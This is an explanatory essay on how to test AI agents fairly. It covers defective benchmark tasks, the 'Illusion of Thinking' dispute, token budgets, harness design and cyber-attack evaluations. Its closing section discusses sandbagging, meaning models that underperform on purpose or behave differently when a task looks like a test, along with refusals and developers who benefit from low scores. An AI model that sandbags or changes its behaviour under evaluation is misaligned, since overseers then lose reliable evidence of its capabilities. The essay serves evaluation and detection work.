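Even mathematics benchmarks, where an answer is either right or wrong, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The old scores were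 therefore still of some use for choosing between models, but they were poor evidence of what models couldn't do.

### Correcting the score

Where some tasks are unsolvable, the simplest correction is to divide by the share that isn't. If a model scores 40% on a test and 30% of the items are unsolvable, its score on the solvable ones is

$$\frac{0.40}{1 - 0.30} = 0.57.$$

A model that seemed to fail most of the test in fact solved more than half of what anyone could have solved.

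Dividing a score by the share of sound tasks corrects it only if the broken tasks are unsolvable. The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, dividing by 0.70 gives 115%, so a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A model may also guess what an unclear task requires, or remember it from elsewhere. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter it recalled from the project's release notes, which the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. A careful correction therefore removes the broken tasks from both the successes and the failures, then recomputes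 the score.

A score of zero has no successes to remove. Suppose the company's engineers go through the 50 tasks and find that 15 are defective, because the hidden tests demand function names that the fault reports never mention. The agent has now failed 35 fair tasks instead of 50. The 95% upper bound on its success rate becomes

$$1 - 0.05^{1/35} \approx 0.082,$$

or about 8%, where it had been about 6%. The observed rate is still zero, and the company just has less evidence than it thought. If it believes that a capable agent would repair 10% of such faults, the chance of that agent scoring zero rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, which is still low.

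However, throwing out the 15 tasks wastes evidence, because the company has the repairs the agent submitted. An engineer can read each one and judge whether it works. The company would learn more from one working repair than from recalculating the score on the other 35 tasks. After that, the engineers can correct the hidden tests and rerun the 15 tasks.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

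Defective tasks and real limits can occur in the same experiment, so its critics and defenders may both have evidence. Both occurred in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be increased in steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one, which takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. The models had to list every move.

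In each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less working, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had a fundamental limit in reasoning, and many readers took this to mean that the models didn't really reason.

Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the models' apparent limits came from the experiment's own constraints. The paper listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its main objections can be checked one by one.

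The most damaging problem was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across under the rules with a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had marked the models as failing those puzzles, so these failures were spurious.

Lawsen's objection that the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle wouldn't fit into the models' permitted output was only partly right. At roughly 10 tokens per move, 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, against a limit of 64,000, so failing at that size shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning. But 10 disks need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first wrong move after about 100 moves.

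Lawsen also reported that models succeeded at 15 disks when he asked for a short program that prints the moves. This is a different test, because the program is a textbook exercise that the models had surely seen in training, and writing it doesn't require them to keep track of thousands of moves. But the result does show that the failure wouldn't matter much wherever a model can write and run code.

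Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they gave models only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the prompts let them work through the puzzle in stages.

The evidence still supports the narrower claim that reasoning models of early 2025, working without code, became unreliable at writing out long sequences of moves well before they reached their output limit. Even this doesn't require a sudden loss of ability at some puzzle size, because a small, constant error rate can look like a collapse when only a perfect list counts. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without error 36% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time will almost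 never do so. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why they did no better when the prompt gave them the algorithm, so those two findings remain the better evidence of a real limit.

### Having people attempt the tasks

An evaluation should include attempts by skilled people under the same conditions as the agent, because they may notice defects in the tasks. An engineer who tried to solve the six-pair River Crossing puzzle, for example, would probably have noticed that something was wrong. In the GPT-4o evaluation, METR's contractors attempted most of the tasks in the same environments the agents used. A single human success shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. Human failure is harder to interpret, since the task may be defective or just difficult, and METR had at most two people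 attempt each task.

The company should therefore have an engineer work from the same fault report as the agent, use the same command line, and submit the repair to the same hidden tests. If the engineer already knows the codebase or asks a colleague what the report means, the test conditions are no longer the same.

Even a task that people can do may be unfair to a machine. METR's list of task bugs includes websites that block automated visitors and tasks in which people had relied on background information that the agent couldn't get. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction between performance and competence to this problem more generally and called for "species-fair" comparisons. Before researchers conclude that a person and a machine differ in some ability, they should check that the two faced equivalent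 constraints. Millière and Rathkopf later applied the same distinction to language models.

One of Firestone's examples concerns images that fool image-recognition systems. A system may label a pattern that looks like television static as a robin, which no person would do. But the system has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which may not include "static", whereas people can say whatever they like. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people had to choose from labels as the machine does, and guess which one it had picked. They chose the machine's label far more often than chance. This shows that part of the apparent gap came from the different rules for answering, though it doesn't show that people see a robin in the static. Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine or the machine's limits on people, and sometimes giving each a different task suited to it.

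Researchers in animal behaviour learned from their own mistakes that a test itself can cause failure. Elephants had a reputation for intelligence, but they had failed insight tests that required them to use a stick to reach food. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder and colleagues (2011) hung food overhead and gave three elephants sticks and other objects. A seven-year-old male didn't use the sticks to get the food, but he rolled a large plastic cube under it and stood on the cube, without any earlier trial and error. When the experimenters removed the cube, he used other objects in the same way. Foerder and colleagues suggested that the stick had been the problem in the earlier studies. An elephant finds food by smell and touch with its trunk, which it can't do well while holding a stick.

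Only one of the three elephants solved the problem, but that was enough to refute a claim that elephants can't. The redesign was also fair, because it removed an obstacle that had nothing to do with insight and still left the animal to work out the solution. Placing the cube under the food would have been unfair, because it would have removed part of the problem.

Suppose the repair agent's harness displays files 100 lines at a time, which suits a person at a screen, and the agent loses track of long functions. Letting it read whole files would remove an obstacle unrelated to finding faults, whereas telling it which file contains the fault would do part of the job for it. A success with that hint wouldn't count towards the score, but the company would learn a good deal about why the agent had failed.

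### Supplying a missing step

When a task has several steps but only the final result is scored, removing part of the task helps diagnose a failure. If the agent fails because it looked in the wrong file, the log contains no evidence about whether it could have repaired the right one. The company can find out by giving the agent the right file and rerunning the test.

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images and video as well as text. They broke 10 complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depended on which. They then tested 12 models on each step with no help, with correct answers to the steps before it, and with incorrect ones. Without help, the models did worst on the steps that called for reasoning, with an average accuracy of 0.41, so reasoning looked like their main weakness. With correct earlier answers, this rose to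 0.72, which Hu and colleagues count as removing 54% of the errors. Weaknesses in spatial steps and steps about the order of events persisted more. Accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.67 on the spatial steps and from 0.46 to 0.61 on the steps about order, so about three-quarters of the errors remained in both.

An agent's weakest step is often not the one where supplying the answer helps most. In one task, supplying the answer to an early step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, although a different step had the lowest score when tested alone. Across the tasks, supplying the single most helpful answer achieved 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. The company should therefore try supplying each answer in turn instead of relying on separate tests of each skill.

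Even incorrect earlier answers improved accuracy on the reasoning steps in 10 of the 12 models, presumably because they showed how the problem divides into parts. Some of the improvement from correct answers may have the same source, so as a control, the company should name a plausible but wrong file in some runs. If the agent does much better with the right file than with the wrong one, it lacked the location. If both help about equally, it may just need a prompt that tells it to settle on a file before it starts editing.

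Supplying one step can also leave the score at zero when the agent is weak at several. In the earlier example, the agent had to get five steps right and managed each 30% of the time. If the company supplies the file, four steps remain and the success rate is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, so the agent would still score 0 of 50 about two times in three. It is better to start by supplying every step except the last. The same agent would then succeed on about 15 of the 50 tasks, and the company could withdraw the help one step at a time to see where the successes stop. An agent that still scores zero with four of the five steps done for it almost certainly can't do the fifth in that harness.

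## Giving the system enough compute, tools and effort

Suppose the company has removed its 15 defective tasks and found nothing wrong with its harness, but the agent still scores 0 of 35. The agent may have run out of tokens. An engineer stopped after ten minutes would also repair very few faults in a codebase of several thousand files, and her result would be a poor measure of her ability.

### The capability curve

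A capability curve plots a system's score against the compute it is allowed to use. Compute is usually measured in tokens and plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, recommends in *More compute, more capability* that evaluators report this curve instead of a single score.

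They don't need a separate test for each point on it. They can run the tasks under a high cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI-led study, define the curve for pass-or-fail tasks as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

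where $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ever succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used by its first success. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if that success came within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise.

Once a run succeeds, it stays counted as a success, so the curve can only rise or stay flat as the token budget grows. If it is still rising when the test stops, some of the runs marked as failures would probably have succeeded with more tokens. The score is then a lower bound on what the same model could do in the same harness.

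Before paying for more tokens, the company should check how its runs ended. A run that used all 2 million tokens while the agent was still searching might have succeeded with more. A run that ended after 300,000 tokens because the agent submitted a wrong repair would probably have ended the same way with a higher cap, unless the agent had been allowed to try again.

### What larger budgets added

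McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results on two sets of cyber tasks, which brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models took all seven. Their harness was deliberately simple, with three features that many evaluations lack:

- The token cap was 5 to 30 million per run on the five main benchmarks.
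- When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on. This is called compaction, and it lets a run continue beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, although a second model ended the run if the answers became repetitive.

The table shows how much the average score rose as the budget increased from what published evaluations typically allow to the study's cap. Where published budgets cover a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

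| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs at a command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real codebases | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
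| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads on the two large gains are nearly as wide as the gains themselves, so 12 points does not reliably predict how much any particular model would gain. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so a 12-point gain amounts to between one and two problems.

Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from help that a real user may not have. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, which researchers call oracle feedback. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved. The gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without. Someone asking a hard research question doesn't get this feedback, but an attacker often does, because they can see whether an exploit worked. The repair agent can run the program's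 own tests, but this feedback is less reliable because a wrong repair may pass them.

The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct repair once they had it.

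SWE-Bench Pro is the benchmark closest to the company's test. Its gain of 0.3 points came from raising the cap from 16 to 30 million tokens, so it doesn't show that extra tokens hardly matter at the company's cap of 2 million. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro). Most of that improvement doesn't appear in the table because published evaluations of these benchmarks often allow several million tokens already.

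Letting the model resubmit helped more. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs with a correct repair rose by about 14 percentage points between the first submission and the best result, and by nearly 13 points even without feedback. Models achieved 90% of that gain within three or four submissions. The company's agent gets one submission per task, so testing it with three more would take few resources.

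### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

The cyber results show that a modest token cap can make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI summarises performance on narrow cyber tasks by a model's 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI reports that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, without changing the models, raised the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. These horizons come from a statistical fit, so the figures are only approximate.

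AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely made much difference, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a mistake. A token cap that was high enough when an evaluator checked it in 2024 may well be too low now.

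AISI also tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it, while *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* put the time at 14 hours. In that paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, and the best single run in the study completed 22. Increasing the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Getting this improvement took no particular technical skill, which matters to the security team because a customer who knows nothing about prompts or harnesses can still pay for more tokens.

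Longer tasks need more tokens because they involve more files to read, more commands to run and more mistakes to undo. AISI looked at 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks, and for each task took the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

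AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. These figures rise faster with task length than the fitted exponent implies, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Still, they suggest that a cap of 2 million tokens would not affect one-minute tasks but would cut off many tasks that take hours. If an experienced engineer needs three hours for a typical fault in the company's test, the cap may have been too low for nearly every task, in which case a capable agent would also have scored zero.

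The company can check this by timing the engineers who attempt its tasks. The estimate will be rough, since individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested the relationship only in software and cyber work. The trend also covers only tasks that some agent has solved. Unsolved tasks may need more tokens than it predicts, or may be impossible for current models however many tokens they use.

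A token cap can also distort the measured speed of progress, because newer models get more out of large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the hard tasks, and did so more consistently, but their token use fell unevenly. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at relatively small budgets, while later ones generally kept improving as budgets grew.

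### Has the curve flattened?

To decide whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score $y$ at the cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

Doubling a token budget is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale ($\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$), so dividing the gain from a doubling by 0.301 gives the gain in points per tenfold increase. A gain below 1 point counts as a plateau. By this measure, TerminalBench scores were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models, and scores on the narrow cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million for all ten models tested. HealthBench scores had flattened for every model within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

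Now suppose the company reruns its 35 sound tasks with a cap of 20 million tokens and compaction switched on. The agent has still solved none after 2 million tokens, but it has solved 4 after 10 million and 6 after 20 million. The plateau measure is

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{6/35 - 4/35}{0.301} = \frac{0.057}{0.301} \approx 0.19,$$

or about 19 points per tenfold increase. The original score of zero reflected the budget, at least for those six tasks, and the new score of 17% is itself only a lower bound.

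The 19-point estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two late successes. A 95% interval for the share of runs that succeed between 10 and 20 million tokens is about 0.7% to 19%, which corresponds to a slope of 2 to 64 points. Even the bottom of that range is above the 1-point threshold, so the company can be fairly confident that its curve hasn't flattened. It can't be confident about the result at 40 million tokens. The agent would solve 8 tasks if each doubling kept adding the same amount, but AISI still lists predicting the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with smaller ones as an open question.

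Showing that a curve *has* flattened takes far more data. If the company had seen no successes between 10 and 20 million tokens, the measured slope would be zero, but by the rule of three, late successes could still occur in up to 8% of runs, which would give a slope of 27 points. A slope below 1 point means that fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000 succeed in the second half of the budget, and establishing that would take about 1,000 runs without a late success. The published plateaus on FrontierMath have the same problem. Each curve rests on 60 runs (12 problems with five runs each), so one late success would have put a model above the threshold.

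The height of a plateau also matters. On "The Last Ones", the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, plateaued because it could apparently get no further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, plateaued because it was already completing most of the steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the six models solved an average of 67% of their 100 tasks in a single long run. If those 100 tasks were typical of the benchmark, there were few sound tasks left for extra tokens to help with, which may explain the flat curve.

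A plateau in scores is evidence only about the protocol that produced it. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly helped. But when McFadyen and colleagues scored its tasks as pass or fail and split the same 10 million tokens among ten independent attempts, the share of tasks with at least one pass rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, that share rose from 42% to 61%. Many short attempts give a model more chances to start with a good approach, although a user still has to recognise the good answer.

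For the company's kind of task, one long attempt is usually a better use of tokens than several short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because short attempts often ended before making any progress. A company with 20 million tokens per task should therefore probably not split them into ten attempts of 2 million.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

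Extra tokens are of limited use if the harness discards what the agent learned with them. A dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, shows how large this effect can be. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number people need.

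A test harness can lower a model's score by discarding information the model needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which looked like good evidence that it couldn't learn in unfamiliar surroundings. OpenAI examined some of its attempts, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human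 tester scored 48%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next flagship model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for a Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Some of the results, with the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars, were:

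| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. More reasoning helped considerably in the Standard harness but never made up for the lost memory. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less to run. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness and kept raising the reasoning effort would have concluded that the model's limit was about 63%.

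OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also argued that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

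Much of the disagreement is about whether the skill being tested includes a model's ability to manage its own notes. If it does, the Provider Adapter does part of the model's job, much as naming the faulty file would do part of the repair agent's job. ARC Prize leans toward this view, since it expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness. If the skill is only working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, deleting the model's reasoning after every move adds an unrelated obstacle, and it is fair to remove that obstacle.

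The higher score is usually the better guide to what Astra can do in deployment, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products, and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. A business that puts the model in a minimal harness should expect performance closer to the lower score. The harness also affects other companies' models. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

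But a more elaborate harness doesn't always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's plain default harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither product appeared to outperform the defaults, although critics had suspected that the defaults were holding models back, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI had put into their own coding harnesses. The results probably differ from those on ARC-AGI-3 because the ARC-AGI-3 harness withheld something the models needed and METR's didn't. The company should therefore find out what its own harness does when the agent's working text fills up. If it silently drops the oldest part, the agent may spend most of a 20-million-token run rereading files.

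### Matching the testers to the real users

The right amount of effort depends on which users the conclusion is about. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject, and the compute they can afford as ways in which malicious users differ. Someone with money but no skill can raise the token cap and run the agent many times. An experienced attacker can also write better prompts and recognise a half-finished exploit worth pursuing. A well-funded group can do all of this and also have several copies of the model criticise each other's work, or fine-tune the model if its developer allows that.

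The security team has to test with the skill and budget of the strongest customer it can't rule out. If that customer is a professional penetration tester with a budget of 100 million tokens per target, a test run by a general software engineer with 2 million tokens is weak evidence about the risk. The engineering team should test with the skill and budget of its own staff. A specialist who spent a month tuning the harness might get the agent to repair a third of the faults, but that result would mislead the team if nobody at the company will do that work.

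AISI's checklist for this work begins with standard experimental practice, such as establishing a baseline and running a pilot study. The next steps are to fix the agent's worst failures, make sure it uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to reason step by step. AISI's researchers also report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. A record like this would make a low score much more convincing, because a sceptic could see what the testers had tried. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

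Elicitation can also make a score too high if testers tailor a prompt to particular tasks. METR guards against this with separate development and test sets. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, recommends three sets. Evaluators explore freely on 2 to 5 tasks, tune their settings on roughly 70 to 80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. The guidance leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, but states that many of its practices also apply to agents.

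With 35 tasks, the company might use 3 for exploring, 24 for tuning and 8 for the final score. Eight is too few, because after a score of 0 of 8, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 31%. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. The company should write more tasks or use fewer for tuning.

Keeping some tasks untouched during tuning matters less for the security team, because even a repair made during tuning shows what the system can do, provided the testers haven't given away the answer. The engineering team needs to know how *often* the system will succeed on new faults, and estimating that requires untouched tasks.

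### When to stop

Large token budgets often cost less than you might expect. In AISI's cyber tests with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of the company's 35 tasks would cost about $1,750. The expense grows when evaluators test many models on hundreds of tasks, or when they need a thousand runs to establish a plateau.

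Irregular proposes cost per success as a guide, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The figure is very high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows and eventually rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests evaluators look for the lowest point.

That rule works well for the engineering team but can make the security team stop too early. If the company's runs end only when they succeed or run out of tokens, then with a cap of 10 million tokens the agent uses at most 350 million tokens for 4 repairs, or 88 million per repair. With a cap of 20 million, it uses at most 660 million for 6 repairs, or 110 million per repair. The cap with the lowest cost per repair is therefore probably nearer 10 million. The engineering team might reasonably stop there and compare the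 cost of a repair with an engineer's wages. An attacker who needs one particular exploit, and expects to earn a lot from it, will keep spending past the point where exploits are cheapest on average.

The security team has two better stopping rules. It can stop when more tokens, more attempts and changes to the harness have all stopped raising the score, in enough runs to make the plateau reliable. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" along these lines, by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing. Or the team can stop at a budget larger than any plausible attacker would spend. This second rule doesn't require a plateau, but it requires an estimate of the attacker's resources, which will go out of date as tokens get cheaper and people invent better harnesses.

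If the company can't afford to do either, it can still report that the agent repaired 6 of 35 faults within 20 million tokens and that the curve was still rising. Many published results include less information than this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on their five main benchmarks, and 42 of them didn't state a token budget. Nearly half didn't state how many answers the model could submit. Someone who finds a low score in one of these sources can't tell whether the model would have scored higher with a larger budget or more submissions.

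## Checking for deliberate or trained underperformance

With the higher token cap, the company's agent repairs 6 of 35 faults instead of none. That score is a fair measure only if the agent was trying to repair the faults and its testers wanted to find out what it could do. If either assumption is false, more compute may not help. For example, an agent that refuses a task in its first reply will still do so if the cap rises from 2 million tokens to 20 million.

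### Four causes and what they look like

| Cause | What the results look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in safety training | The agent declines, or does a milder task than the one set. Failures cluster on tasks that sound harmful | Test a version trained not to refuse |
| Imitation of weaker human work | The quality of the work follows the quality of the surrounding text. The mistakes look like an average programmer's | Ask for expert work, or fine-tune on it |
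| Sandbagging by the model | One skill lags far behind related ones, or the score depends on whether the task looks like a test. There may be no visible sign | Look for below-chance scores, and fine-tune on a few correct examples |
| Weak effort by a developer who benefits from a low score | The developer used a small budget, a plain harness and few attempts. Outside testers get higher scores | Compare the effort with what the developer puts into scores it advertises |

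Imitation can occur because a language model first learns by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. A model that continues mediocre code with more mediocre code is doing what this training rewarded, even if it could write something better. Later training on whether programs work should weaken the habit, though perhaps not equally for every kind of task. If the company's codebase is full of hurried patches, the agent may add another. The company can tell the agent to work to the standard of the project's best engineer and see whether the score rises. The company could also tidy the code around each fault, but a higher score would then be harder to interpret because tidy code is also easier to read. Imitation is a better explanation for bad repairs than for runs in which the agent never found the fault.

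A developer gains from a high score on a benchmark that customers read, but it may gain from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, which can let it release the model with fewer safeguards. This incentive can affect results even if nobody cheats. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI read the attempts and found two settings that had held the model back. A developer has much less reason to look for such settings after a reassuringly low score on a test of attack skills. Deliberate manipulation is also possible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, warns that bad actors could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

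The best remedy is a tester who has nothing to gain from either result and has the same access to the model as the developer. Without such a tester, the developer can at least state its doubts. In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was weak at deception, but said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of that ability. The developer should also consider its own incentives. For example, an engineer who expects the agent to take over part of her job may put less effort into improving its harness.

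### Refusals as false negatives

A false negative is a test result that wrongly indicates that something is absent. Refusals produce false negatives when evaluators count a refusal as a failure and then treat the score as a measure of ability.

Suppose the security team writes 40 new tasks in which the agent has to exploit a fault on a private copy of a program. The agent refuses 24 of them, fails at 14, and succeeds at 2, for a score of 5%. If it had attempted all 40, it could have scored anywhere from 5% to 65%, depending on how many of the 24 it solved. It succeeded at 2 of the 16 tasks it attempted, or 12.5%, but that is a good estimate for the refused tasks only if they were about as difficult as the attempted ones. Their difficulty may well differ, since a model is more likely to refuse a task that looks dangerous.

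The wording of a task can affect how often a model refuses it, even when the content stays the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It reports that the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it described one as a test of its boundaries. The study covers one fairly small model and shows a correlation, but it gives evaluators a reason to try several wordings before they treat a refusal as final.

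The more thorough check is to test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. The security team could then see how many of the 24 tasks the agent can do. But Taylor and colleagues point out that this training could leave a model that accepts every task and does some of them badly. When they tried it on models that other researchers in the study had trained to underperform, refusals fell almost to zero, while scores on the capability tests generally declined. A low score from a non-refusing version is therefore not due to refusals, but it could still be due to sandbagging.

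### Scoring worse than guessing

Neuropsychologists have a test for patients who may be exaggerating memory loss, for instance to support an insurance claim. They show the patient a list of words, then a series of pairs, each with one word from the list and one new word. The patient has to pick the word from the list. Someone who remembers nothing can only guess and should get about half of the pairs right. Someone who gets far fewer right has probably recognised the words and avoided them.

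With 50 pairs, a patient who guesses will get 25 right on average. The probability of getting 15 or fewer is

$$P(X \le 15) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{50}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.003,$$

or about 1 in 300. A score of 15 is thus worse than ignorance can easily explain, and it is evidence that the patient has the very memory he appears to lack.

The company can't apply this to its repair tasks, because guessing at a repair in a codebase of thousands of files almost never succeeds, and a score can't fall below zero. It can instead write a test of 50 questions, each of which shows the agent two passages from the same program and asks which one contains a fault. A score near 25 would suggest that the agent can't recognise these faults, and a score of 40 would show that it often can, even if it then fails to repair them. A score of 15 would be well below chance and would call for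 an investigation.

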